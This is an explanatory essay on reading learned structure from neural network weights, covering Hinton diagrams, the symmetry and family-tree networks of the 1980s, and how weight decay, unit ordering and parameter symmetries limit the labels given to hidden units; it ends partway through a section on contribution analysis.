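# Reading learned structure from neural network weights: Hinton diagrams and the problem of interpretation

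## Networks, weights and the problem of interpretation

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another and whether the effect is positive or negative. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task, such as reading handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text. The weights then store what the network has learned. Since the 1980s, researchers have printed tables of weights, drawn the tables as pictures, and tried to work out what the parts of the network represent.

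Anyone who holds a trained network can list every weight in it, but no person chose the weights, so nobody ever wrote down what they mean. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain that a network is called a "black box" because we know the learned parameters and the computation that uses them, but cannot simply read off the knowledge they encode. Today's systems are vastly bigger than those of the 1980s, but their basic components have changed less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes general-purpose AI as layers of "neurons" with weights between them, relying on patterns that the model finds during training rather than ones programmers code by hand.

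### From one unit to a trained network

A unit does its work in two steps. It multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection and adds up the products, along with a constant called the bias:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b

Then it passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function to get its output. A common choice is the sigmoid, which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

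A unit might have a bias of 6.4 and two incoming connections, each with a weight of −8.8. If both senders output 0, the total is 6.4 and the unit's output is 0.998. If one sender outputs 1, the total falls to −2.4 and the output to about 0.08. So this unit is on by default, and either sender can switch it off.

The numbers come from a real but very small network. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained it to detect mirror symmetry. Six input units in a row each take the value 0 or 1, and the output unit should turn on only when the row reads the same from both ends. Between the input and output units are two hidden units, whose role comes from training rather than from the designer. The task needs these hidden units because a single input value, taken alone, is no evidence about symmetry. Adding up evidence from each of the six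 inputs therefore can't detect it.

The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and backpropagation then adjusted them. Backpropagation runs an example forward through the network and compares the output with the desired one. The error, E, is half the squared difference. The method then works backwards from the output layer, using the chain rule, to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. In the simplest version, every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. Changing the weights one at a time and measuring the error would give the same information, but as Hinton (1992) points out in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, that takes a separate trial for every weight. The symmetry network needed 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows.

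After training, the weights from the six inputs to one of the hidden units were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. Rumelhart and colleagues could explain what these weights do. Weights at mirror positions cancel, so a symmetrical row gives both hidden units a total of zero from the inputs. A negative bias then keeps them off, and the output unit stays on. The row 1 0 1 0 0 1 is not symmetrical, so the first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 14.2 = 7.2, comes on and suppresses the output. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible patterns in one half of the row produces a different sum, which only its mirror image in the other half can balance.

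That is close to the best case for reading weights. The network has 14 weights and three biases, and the explanation covers nearly all of them. Hinton describes a network for recognizing handwritten digits with 256 input units, nine hidden units and 10 output units, which has 2,394 weights, excluding biases. The largest language models have hundreds of billions.

### Weights and activations

A weight belongs to a connection and stays fixed after training, while an activation is a unit's output for a particular input and changes with the input. People new to the subject often confuse the two. In the symmetry network, the weight of 14.2 stays the same for every input row, but the activation of the hidden unit at the end of that connection is close to 1 for the row 1 0 1 0 0 1 and close to 0 for the same row reversed.

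Chris Olah, a researcher who works on reverse engineering neural networks, compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A reader learns very little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, and a compiled program has no variable names to help. Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that we can likewise understand a weight only if we understand the two activations it connects, because the weight describes how one affects the other. The symmetry network was easy to interpret partly because each connection into the hidden units came from an input whose meaning was known. In a network with many layers, most connections run from one hidden unit to another, and neither unit's meaning is known in advance.

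*Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, discusses networks that store memories as patterns of activity. While a pattern is inactive, it does not exist anywhere in the network, but the connection strengths make it possible to re-create it. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no memory has its own place in the table of weights.

Weights and recorded activations provide different kinds of evidence. The weights determine what the network would do on every possible input, though working this out may be very hard. A record of activations is easier to interpret, but it covers only the inputs somebody chose to present.

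### Why hidden units come without labels

In Hinton's digit network, each input unit indicates whether there is ink in one small area of the image, and each output unit stands for one digit. The people who built the network chose these labels, and training makes the output units match theirs. When the image shows a 3, any activity in the unit for 8 counts as error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. By the end of training, the unit for 3 responds mainly to images of 3s.

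Rumelhart and colleagues define hidden units as those whose actual or desired states are "not specified by the task". Backpropagation determines whether slightly more or less activity in a hidden unit would have reduced the error on a given example, but not what that activity should represent. Earlier networks called perceptrons avoided this difficulty because people fixed the connections into their intermediate units by hand, but as a result those units learned no representations of their own. Older models in psychology also avoided it. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* contrasts these models, in which each theoretical entity represents something in particular, with typical neural networks, which have dozens or hundreds of simple units and many more connections.

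Hidden units would be easier to interpret if each stood for one recognisable thing, as in a local representation, where each item has its own unit. The stock example is the "grandmother neuron", a single cell that fires when you think of your grandmother. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, the usual training methods naturally produce distributed representations. Its example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk came to distinguish consonants from vowels through two characteristic patterns of activity across all its hidden units, rather than through one unit for each.

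Distributed schemes have real advantages. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the change in weights will affect what it predicts about gorillas too, with no extra machinery. There is also an argument from efficiency, which Hinton and colleagues work out for units that record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions. Each unit comes on when the point falls inside its own zone, and the zones overlap. With n zones of radius r, the accuracy of the whole set is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. Making the zones larger therefore makes the code more accurate, which is the opposite of what most people would guess. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. (The result holds only if there are few points to record at once. When they crowd together, the patterns blur.)

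This makes the network harder to interpret, because each unit now responds to a wider range of things. A unit's label is therefore less informative, while the combination of active units is more informative. Hinton and colleagues concede that local units make it easier for the theorist to know what the parts represent. But they warn that if the network relies on the entire pattern of activity, a feeling of having understood it part by part "can often be illusory".

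### The hermeneutic problem

Since the labels are missing, the analyst has to supply them, a task that resembles hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, which developed around texts. Mantzavinos, in *Hermeneutics*, traces its systematic beginnings to ancient commentary on the Homeric epics, where readers looked for a deeper sense beneath passages that seemed false or improper. The Latin word *hermeneutica* came much later, in a 1630 textbook by Johann Conrad Dannhauer, who wanted a general method for telling the true meaning of a text from a false one. In 1808 the philologist Friedrich Ast described a circle that the field has discussed ever since, in which a reader needs the parts to understand the whole and the whole to understand the parts. Later philosophers extended the concern to everything that readers bring with them. Inwood (1998), in *Hermeneutics*, asks whether always coming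 to a text with presuppositions makes any interpretation arbitrary, or at least open to endless revision.

The same worry applies to weights. Researchers labelled one hidden unit "generation" in a network trained on family trees. To name a unit in this way, an analyst needs some prior idea of which names would make sense for the task. The hermeneutic problem is that the resulting reading then looks like evidence that the idea was right. Harnad (1990) calls this kind of reflection "spuriously self-confirming" in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*.

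### Three questions about any reading

Someone who says "this unit stands for asymmetry" is claiming that the pattern is in the weights, that "asymmetry" is the right label for it, and that the network itself represents asymmetry. These claims need different evidence.

In the symmetry network, the weights at mirror positions are equal in magnitude and opposite in sign, which anyone can check against the printed numbers. Patterns in larger tables are harder to confirm, because people readily see stripes and clusters in random numbers too. To trust a pattern there, one has to know how often an equally striking one would appear by chance.

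Even in this small network, the obvious label for a hidden unit, "asymmetry detector", is wrong. Of the 64 possible rows, 56 are asymmetrical. Reversing any of these switches which hidden unit comes on, so each unit responds to only 28 of them. More accurately, one unit comes on when the first half of the row scores higher than the second, with the three positions in each half worth 14.2, −3.6 and 7.2 points, counting inwards from the end. This label fits, but an analyst would be unlikely to have thought of it beforehand. Both labels are consistent with every weight in the table and differ only in the function they assign to the unit.

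Even if the pattern is real and the label fits, this doesn't show that the network represents anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although no system need be representing it. An observer can read the age from the rings because the two vary together, and might read a label from a hidden unit only because those two vary together as well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries it, from its content, which is what the state is about. Identifying the vehicle leaves open a further question they raise, which is what makes a given state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things.

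Philosophers have proposed tests for whether a state inside a system represents something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets three conditions: the state carries the information, the system uses it, and the state can misrepresent. The third condition is disputed, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it. A hidden unit in the symmetry network does well on the first two, because it carries information about the row and the output unit depends on it for the right answer. It is much harder to say what it would mean for the hidden unit to misrepresent a row.

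## The Hinton diagram and the family-tree network

Rumelhart and colleagues drew the symmetry network with the weight beside each of its 14 connections. Their 1986 letter also describes a network with 576 connections that answers questions about two families. Few readers would find a pattern in a list of that many weights, so the letter shows some of them as a picture, in a style now called a Hinton diagram after Geoffrey Hinton.

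### How to read the diagram

A Hinton diagram contains one square for each weight. The square's area is proportional to the weight's magnitude, and its colour gives the sign, usually white for positive and black for negative on a grey background. Its position shows which two units the weight connects. In the simplest layout, each row belongs to a receiving unit and each column to a sending unit, so a row shows the weights coming into one unit (its receptive field) and a column shows the weights going out of one unit (its projective field).

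Hinton diagrams are appealing mostly because large weights stand out and weights near zero are almost invisible against the grey background. But the sizes are easy to misjudge, because a weight corresponds to the area of its square, not its width. The code in the SciPy Cookbook's *Hinton diagrams with matplotlib* takes a square root before drawing. In the symmetry network, the largest weights are 14.2 and the smallest 3.6, a ratio of nearly four to one, but the square for 14.2 would be only about twice as wide as the square for 3.6.

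The sizes of squares can be compared within one Hinton diagram, but between diagrams only if both use the same scale. By default, the drawing function described in *Hinton graph of weight matrix*, a help page for neural-network software, scales the squares to the largest weight in the table. An untrained symmetry network, with random weights no larger than 0.3, would therefore get squares as big as those of the trained network.

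### Early diagrams and a rival

Hinton and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski were drawing weights this way by 1984. Their networks were Boltzmann machines, in which units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on the weights, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. *Learning Semantic Features* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1984) shows each unit as a grey box that serves as a small map of the whole network. A white or black rectangle in the box represents the connection to the unit at that position on the map. Every connection therefore appears twice, once in the box of each unit it joins. No unit connects to itself, so the unit's own position in its box shows its threshold instead.

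The network in that picture was trained on 5,000 pairs of objects, each with one object from A to H and one from S to Z. Objects A to D went with S to V 90% of the time, and E to H went with W to Z equally often. After training, one hidden unit detected whether the first object was one of A to D, the other detected whether the second was one of W to Z, and the two inhibited each other. Hinton and Sejnowski had put the rule into the data, so they knew what a good pair of hidden units would look like.

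In *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) used Hinton diagrams to follow a network through its training. Two groups of four units had to communicate through only two hidden units. One unit in each group was on at a time, and it had to match the unit that was on in the other group. In the ideal solution, each matching pair has its own code, an on-off pattern across the two hidden units. After four rounds of learning the weights were mostly negative, as the units in each group learned to suppress one another. After 60 rounds the codes were nearly in place, but the first and fourth pairs shared one. After 120 rounds each pair had its own. The researchers chose the task partly because they knew what the best solution looked like, so a reader of these diagrams is checking the weights against a known answer.

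Ackley and colleagues also trained a bigger version, with 40 units in each group and ten hidden units. Each visible unit had ten weights to the hidden units, and they measured the similarity between these sets of weights by the cosine of the angle between them. No two sets had a similarity above 0.73, but when the researchers randomly rearranged the same weights, many pairs scored 0.8 or higher. The trained sets were therefore more spread out than they would be by chance, which nobody could have established from the picture alone.

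The name "Hinton diagrams" was in print by 1989, when Wejchert and Tesauro used it in *Neural Network Visualization*. They cited the 1986 book *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which includes a chapter by Hinton and Sejnowski on Boltzmann machines. They objected that the position of a square may have little to do with the layout of the network, and that the diagrams were poor at showing change over time. Their alternative, the bond diagram, draws the network itself, with a circle for each unit and a triangle or line pointing from each unit towards those it connects to. The length of the line shows the size of the weight, and red or blue shows the sign.

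Wejchert and Tesauro tried the bond diagram on the symmetry task, using a network with six inputs and two hidden units. It showed that the outermost pair of inputs had the strongest weights and that the weights grew weaker toward the innermost pair. The order of the pairs depends on the random starting weights. In the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained, the outermost pair is also the strongest, but the innermost pair comes second. A bond diagram makes such structure easy to see because the reader can trace each path from input to output. However, it takes up much more room than a Hinton diagram, and on an ordinary workstation the animated version was fast enough only for networks of up to about 30 weights. Wejchert and Tesauro left networks with thousands of units to future work.

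### Two families and 104 questions

The best-known Hinton diagram comes from *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), which describes the family network more fully than the letter does. Hinton wanted to know whether a network could learn its own patterns for representing people, instead of having the researcher pick them. The network had to learn two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people.

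In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, while Andrew and Christine have James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret, and Jennifer marries Charles. Every English person has a counterpart in the same position in the Italian tree. For example, Roberto corresponds to Christopher and Lucia to Victoria.

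Each training example gives the network a person and one of 12 relationships, and the network must output the person who completes the fact. Given Colin and "has-father", for instance, it should output James. The trees contain 104 such questions but 112 facts, the number given in later accounts, because eight of the questions have two answers. For example, Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, so the output units for both should turn on when the question is who his aunt is.

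The network has 24 input units for people, one for each person, and 12 for relationships. The person units connect to a group of six hidden units, and the relationship units connect to a separate group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, again one for each person. That makes 144 + 72 + 144 + 72 + 144 = 576 weights, not counting biases.

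The input code is deliberately neutral. Exactly one person unit is on at a time, so Colin's input is no more similar to Charlotte's than to Roberto's. Any similarity between people's representations in the hidden layers must come from training.

This code also makes the first table of weights unusually easy to read. The active input unit has an output of 1 and the other 23 have outputs of 0, so the total reaching a hidden unit is just one weight plus the bias:

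x = w(person) + b

If the bias were zero, weights of 3, 0 and −3 would produce activations of about 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, so the 24 squares for one hidden unit are almost a list of its responses to the 24 people. The central layer can't be read this way, because each of its units receives signals from 12 partly active units at once. The two diagrams of weights in Hinton's paper show the connections from people and from relationships to their groups of six units, which make up 216 of the 576 weights.

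Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions, going through the whole set 1,500 times and changing the weights after each sweep. The rule added momentum to the simple downhill step:

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t−1)

The second term carries over part of the previous change, so the weights move a little like a ball rolling downhill through a thick liquid. For the first 20 sweeps ε was 0.005 and α was 0.5, and after that they were 0.01 and 0.9. Hinton counted any output above 0.8 as fully on and any output below 0.2 as fully off. A sigmoid unit can reach exactly 1 only with an infinite input, so without this allowance the weights would keep growing. After training, the network answered all 100 training questions correctly by this standard.

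### The readings, unit by unit

Hinton's diagram of the person weights has six grey blocks, one for each hidden unit. Each block contains 24 squares, with the 12 English people in the top row and their Italian counterparts directly underneath.

Unit 1 mainly distinguishes English people from Italians. Most of the other units don't encode nationality, so an English person and the matching Italian produce very similar patterns across the six units. Hinton takes this as a sign that the network uses the shared shape of the trees to store both families in much the same weights.

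Unit 2 encodes generation. Its activity is at opposite extremes for the oldest and youngest of the three generations and intermediate for the middle one. The questions contain no explicit reference to generations or how many there are.

Unit 6 encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to. Close relatives are usually in the same branch, so knowing one person's branch narrows down the answer.

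In a 2012 lecture, *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton went through these readings square by square. The nationality unit has all positive weights in the top row and all negative weights in the bottom row. The generation unit has four large positive weights at the left, for Christopher, Andrew and their Italian counterparts, followed by some small weights and two large negative ones, for Colin and his counterpart. The same sequence repeats among the women, from Penelope and Christine to Charlotte. For the branch unit, Hinton named the English people with negative weights (Andrew, James, Charles, Christine and Jennifer) and pointed out that all five are on the right-hand side of the tree.

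These features help only if the rest of the network can use them. In Hinton's example, the input is a person from the third generation and a relationship that goes up one generation, so the answer must be from the second generation. The central layer has to combine these two pieces of information, and the later layer of six units has to represent the answer's generation.

None of the six person units encodes sex, which Hinton calls initially surprising. Hinton's explanation is that this is probably because each of the 12 relationship words fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman whether the question is about Colin or Charlotte, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. The diagram for the relationship weights fits this explanation, because one of those six units is entirely devoted to predicting the sex of the answer. Hinton adds that a word such as "spouse" would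 have put more pressure on the network to encode the sex of the person in the question, but the paper reports no run with "spouse" added.

In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton recalls that the psychologist Stuart Sutherland was very impressed that a person could understand the individual features by looking at the learned patterns.

But the network must also use features that Hinton does not name. He labels three of the six person units and one of the six relationship units, but none in the central layer or the layer after it. The three person labels describe Victoria and Margaret identically, since both are English, middle-generation and in the left-hand branch. Yet "Victoria has-husband" should give James and "Margaret has-husband" should give Arthur. To answer both correctly, the network must distinguish the two women in the three unlabelled person units or in details of the labelled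 ones that the labels leave out. The same problem arises with James and Charles, who have different wives.

### The four questions left out

Hinton held out four questions to test whether the network could answer ones it had not been trained on. With one set of random starting weights it got all four right, and with another it got three. An answer counted as right if the correct output was above 0.5 and every other output was below 0.5. The outputs were less clear-cut than for the training questions.

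The accounts differ a little. Rumelhart and colleagues report only a network that got all four right. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton recalled several runs that each got two or three right. The slides *Learning to predict the next word*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, give a figure of about three quarters. Even two out of four is far better than chance, since a random guess among 24 people would be right one time in 24.

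The network could not have done this by remembering which people tend to go together. In each test question, the first person had never appeared with the correct answer in training but had appeared with other answers, so simple correlations would have favored a wrong answer. The weights must therefore capture a wider regularity. In all four tests the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, which is a clue to what that regularity was. Because so few questions were held back, the matching fact about the other family would usually still be in the training set, and a network that shared structure between the trees could use it to produce the answer.

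Four questions is a small test, and the network did not do as well on much harder ones. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, acknowledge that the 1986 network had trouble when many facts were missing from its training. Their newer method represents each person as a short list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix that turns one person's list into an approximation of the related person's list. It could generally complete all 112 facts after training on 84 of them.

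The network's success on the held-out questions is evidence that it learned something general about the families, but it is less direct evidence for the labels given to individual units. A network could pass the same test with information about generation spread across all six units and no single generation unit.

### What weight decay does to the picture

Several of Hinton's design choices affected what the diagram would show. One was to connect the 24 input units representing people to only six hidden units. In the lecture, Hinton says these narrow layers, or bottlenecks, were meant to force the network to learn interesting representations. With six units, the network could not use a separate one for each person.

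Hinton also reduced the size of every weight by 0.2% after every weight change, a procedure called weight decay, "to make it easier to interpret the weights". If a weight makes no difference to the error, only decay changes it, multiplying it by 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.05, over 1,500 sweeps. A weight that started at 0.3, the largest starting value allowed, would end at about 0.015 and practically disappear from the diagram. Without decay it would still be 0.3, and a reader might mistake this leftover from the random starting values for something learned.

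A useful weight stays away from zero because training keeps pushing it back up. After enough sweeps, the push from the error balances the 0.2% lost to decay. The magnitude of a weight is then proportional to the magnitude of ∂E/∂w, so slightly reducing a weight that is twice as large would raise the error twice as steeply. This is why Hinton says that the final size of each weight indicates its usefulness, but usefulness here refers only to the effect of a small change to one weight while all the others stay fixed. Removing the weight completely could have a quite different effect.

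Decay has a less helpful consequence, which Hinton also points out. Shrinking all the weights in this way is equivalent to adding a penalty to the error that grows with the sum of their squares. Suppose one hidden unit influences an output through a weight w. Two hidden units that always have the same activity could have the same total influence through weights of ½w each, and the penalty would be smaller:

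(½w)² + (½w)² = ½w² < w²

One weight of 6 adds 36 to the sum of squares, while two weights of 3 add 18. Weight decay therefore sometimes leads two units to learn very similar weights, each about half the size that one unit would need alone. A Hinton diagram shows them as two similar blocks, with squares about half the area they would have for a single unit. A reader could count one feature as two, or decide that neither block matters much because its squares are small.

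Hinton also ran the version in the diagram for 1,500 sweeps, whereas the network without decay reached negligible error after 573. The diagram therefore shows a network that Hinton trained partly to be readable, and its weights differ somewhat from those the task alone would have produced.

### The order of the squares

Hinton also decided where to put each person. The diagram places the English above the Italians, and each row seems to run from left to right through the men, oldest to youngest, and then through the women in the same order. Paccanaro and Hinton list this order for a later diagram of the same people, and it fits Hinton's description in the lecture. The layout therefore sorts people by nationality, sex and generation.

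In this arrangement, a nationality unit appears as a white row above a black one, and a generation unit fades from white to black twice. A branch unit has no obvious pattern, because the five English people on the right-hand side of the tree are in columns 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11, so it can be recognized only by checking the names against the tree. The layout therefore helped with two of the three readings but can't explain the third. It also didn't produce a feature just because it could display one clearly. A unit for sex would have been one of the easiest to spot, with one half white and the other black, but Hinton found none.

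A small invented example shows how much the order matters. Suppose a hidden unit receives these weights from eight of the people, with each English person above the Italian counterpart:

| | Oldest | Middle | Middle | Youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Andrew +3.1 | Victoria +2.7 | Jennifer +2.9 | Colin +3.3 |
| Italian | Pierro −2.8 | Lucia −3.2 | Angela −3.0 | Alfonso −2.6 |

The top row is positive and the bottom row is negative, so almost anyone would say "nationality". Now put the same eight weights in alphabetical order:

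| Alfonso | Andrew | Angela | Colin | Jennifer | Lucia | Pierro | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.6 | +3.1 | −3.0 | +3.3 | +2.9 | −3.2 | −2.8 | +2.7 |

The signs now run − + − + + − − +, and without the names the row could look random. But the network is unchanged, so each person still sends the same signal to the hidden unit, and the unit still separates the English from the Italians perfectly.

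A random order of all 24 people would almost never show the pattern as two solid blocks. If a row has 12 positive and 12 negative weights, only about one order in 1.35 million puts all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. If someone instead fixes the order in advance and assigns the 12 positive and 12 negative weights at random, there is the same chance that the signs will divide exactly by nationality. A clean split is therefore very strong evidence that the pattern is real, which supports Hinton's reading.

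That argument fails if the analyst arranges the squares after seeing the weights. Anyone can sort a row of random numbers by size to get a smooth change from white to black, then look for something the people at each end have in common. Hinton's order depends on facts about the people, not the sizes of the weights. The paper's picture of the network's activity also puts the English above the Italians, for both the input and the output units.

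## What a weight matrix fixes and what it leaves open

A network's weights and architecture (how many units it has, how they connect and what function each applies to its total input) determine its output for every input. But many settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs, so nobody could work out the weights even from a complete list of inputs and outputs. A change to the weights that leaves every output the same is called a symmetry. If a symmetry can erase a pattern from a Hinton diagram, the network's behaviour alone cannot explain why the pattern is there.

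### Reordering, flipping and rescaling

The simplest symmetry swaps two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The units in the next layer then add up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, so the four hidden layers of Hinton's family network, with 6, 6, 12 and 6 units, have about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ arrangements that all produce the same outputs. Hinton's "unit 1" could have been in any of the six positions. The order doesn't matter when reading a single network, but it does when comparing networks, because there is no reason to expect the third unit in one to match the third unit in another. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that match corresponding units in separately trained networks before merging the networks.

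Another symmetry reverses signs. It is exact for units that use tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid but running from −1 to 1, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the sign of the bias and of every weight into such a unit reverses its output, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels the change. Sigmoid units allow nearly the same trick. If s(x) is the sigmoid, then s(−x) = 1 − s(x), so a unit with outgoing weight w sends on

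w·s(x) = w − w·s(−x)

and the bias of the receiving unit can absorb the constant w. The nationality unit in Hinton's diagram, with its white English row above a black Italian row, could therefore just as well have been black above white. Calling it an "English detector" instead of an "Italian detector" adds nothing. The contrast between the rows survives the flip, and that contrast is the real content of the reading.

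Rescaling works for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the total input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. So multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, changes nothing downstream. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh units. Their outputs level off instead of growing in proportion to the total input.

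Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and an outgoing weight of 10. With α = 10 these become 2, 4 and 1, and in a diagram of the incoming weights the unit's squares become ten times larger in area. The ratio between the two incoming weights is still 1 to 2, so a reader can compare the sizes of squares within the unit. Comparing them with another unit's squares is not reliable unless something such as weight decay has fixed the scale.

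A network with more units than it needs can compute the same function with an even wider range of weights. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue the possibilities for networks with one hidden layer. For example, two units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other, and a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights. Someone looking only at incoming weights could therefore find a convincing pattern in a unit that has no effect on the network's output.

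### Mixing units together

None of these changes blends one unit with another. In a linear network, where each unit simply outputs its total, blending is possible too. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights from inputs to hidden units and W₂ the matrix from hidden units to outputs. Leaving out biases, the whole network multiplies its input by W₂W₁. Now take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes:

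W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The right-hand side is a network with different weights in both layers and the same output for every input.

A tiny invented network shows what this does to labels. It has two inputs: n, which is 1 for an English person and −1 for an Italian, and g, which is 1 for the oldest generation and −1 for the youngest. Let W₁ and W₂ both be the identity matrix, so that one hidden unit carries nationality, the other carries generation, and the outputs report both. Then choose

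A = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], with A⁻¹ = ½A.

The new hidden units carry n + g and n − g. The new outgoing weights are all ½ or −½, and they recover the original outputs:

½(n + g) + ½(n − g) = n
½(n + g) − ½(n − g) = g

| Person | Nationality unit | Generation unit | Sum unit | Difference unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, oldest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| English, youngest | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Italian, oldest | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
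| Italian, youngest | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

An analyst who saw only the altered network would find a unit that is strongly positive for English grandparents, strongly negative for Italian grandchildren and inactive for everyone else. That label is strange but accurate, and no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. Their hidden layers hold the same information in a different basis, or choice of axes. Both layers represent nationality and generation, but only the original has a unit that represents nationality by itself.

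A has four entries with two hidden units and 36 with six, and we can choose them almost freely. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) demonstrate this freedom with a linear network that places items in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that made the hidden activity for the items trace the outline of an elephant without changing the network's outputs on the training items.

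### What a nonlinearity changes

Putting a ReLU on each hidden unit of the small network removes this freedom. The nationality and generation units still give each person a distinct pair of outputs: (1, 1) for the oldest English person, (1, 0) for the youngest, (0, 1) for the oldest Italian and (0, 0) for the youngest. For the same four people, the sum and difference units output (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so the two Italians have identical outputs and no choice of outgoing weights can separate them.

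This happens because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so unmixing the units afterwards does not undo the earlier mixing. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the main symmetries of common components. Any invertible matrix works between linear layers. The paper lists positive rescaling for ReLU and sign flips for tanh, and units can be reordered whenever they all apply the same function. Rescaling, sign flips and reordering do not blend units together. Labelling single units therefore makes more sense in a layer with a nonlinearity, because the unit axes matter to what the network computes. A sensible label may still not exist, for instance when superposition packs more features into a layer than it has units.

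Some parts of modern language models have no such function between their matrices. One is attention, which moves information between words. The model multiplies each word's numbers by one matrix to get a "query" and by another to get a "key", then compares queries with keys. Zhao and colleagues show that for any invertible change to the query matrix, a compensating change to the key matrix keeps every comparison the same. The individual numbers inside a query or key therefore have no fixed meaning.

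Hinton's family network uses sigmoids, which might seem to make its unit labels safe. But the neutral input code, with one input unit for each person, brings the freedom back. Let y₁ and y₂ be the activations of the nationality and generation units, and replace them with

y₁′ = ½(y₁ + y₂) and y₂′ = ½(y₁ − y₂ + 1).

Both new values lie between 0 and 1, and each person has their own weight into each unit, so setting that weight to ln(y′/(1 − y′)) − b gives exactly the required activation. The next layer can recover the old values as y₁ = y₁′ + y₂′ − ½ and y₂ = y₁′ − y₂′ + ½, with its biases absorbing the constants. The altered network gives the same answers to all 104 questions, including the four that Hinton held out, but has neither a nationality unit nor a generation unit. It would differ from the original only if two people were switched on at once, which never happens in the task.

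So Hinton's labels describe the network that training happened to find, and the questions and answers did not determine which network that would be. A nonlinearity ties a function to particular units only when the inputs overlap so much that each unit's response to each input cannot be set separately. Even then, different hidden activity can produce the same outputs if the network has many units and only has to give the right outputs for a limited set of inputs. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

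### Large weights that do nothing

A weight has an effect only when its sending unit is active, so a big square in a Hinton diagram doesn't necessarily mark an important connection. If one corner of the image is blank in every picture of a digit, the weights from that corner are always multiplied by zero and could be enormous without changing any answers. Training doesn't correct them either, because backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the sending unit.

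Correlated inputs can also make weights hard to interpret. If two inputs always have the same value, only the sum of their weights matters, so weights of 1 and 0 are equivalent to weights of 100 and −99. In a diagram, the second pair would make the unit look as if it were built to compare the two inputs. The hidden units of the symmetry network do make such comparisons, which are useful only because the inputs at mirror positions often differ. A reader needs to know how the inputs vary together to tell the two cases apart.

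Small weights can matter more than they appear to. A hundred weights of 0.1 from active units add 10 to a unit's total input, twice as much as one weight of 5, yet their squares would be barely visible in the diagram.

One repair is to multiply each weight by the activity that actually passes through it. Sanger proposed this in 1989 under the name contribution analysis, which Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe and extend. For a sending unit with activation a, an outgoing weight w and an output unit whose target t is 0 or 1, the contribution is

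c = w × a × (2t − 1).

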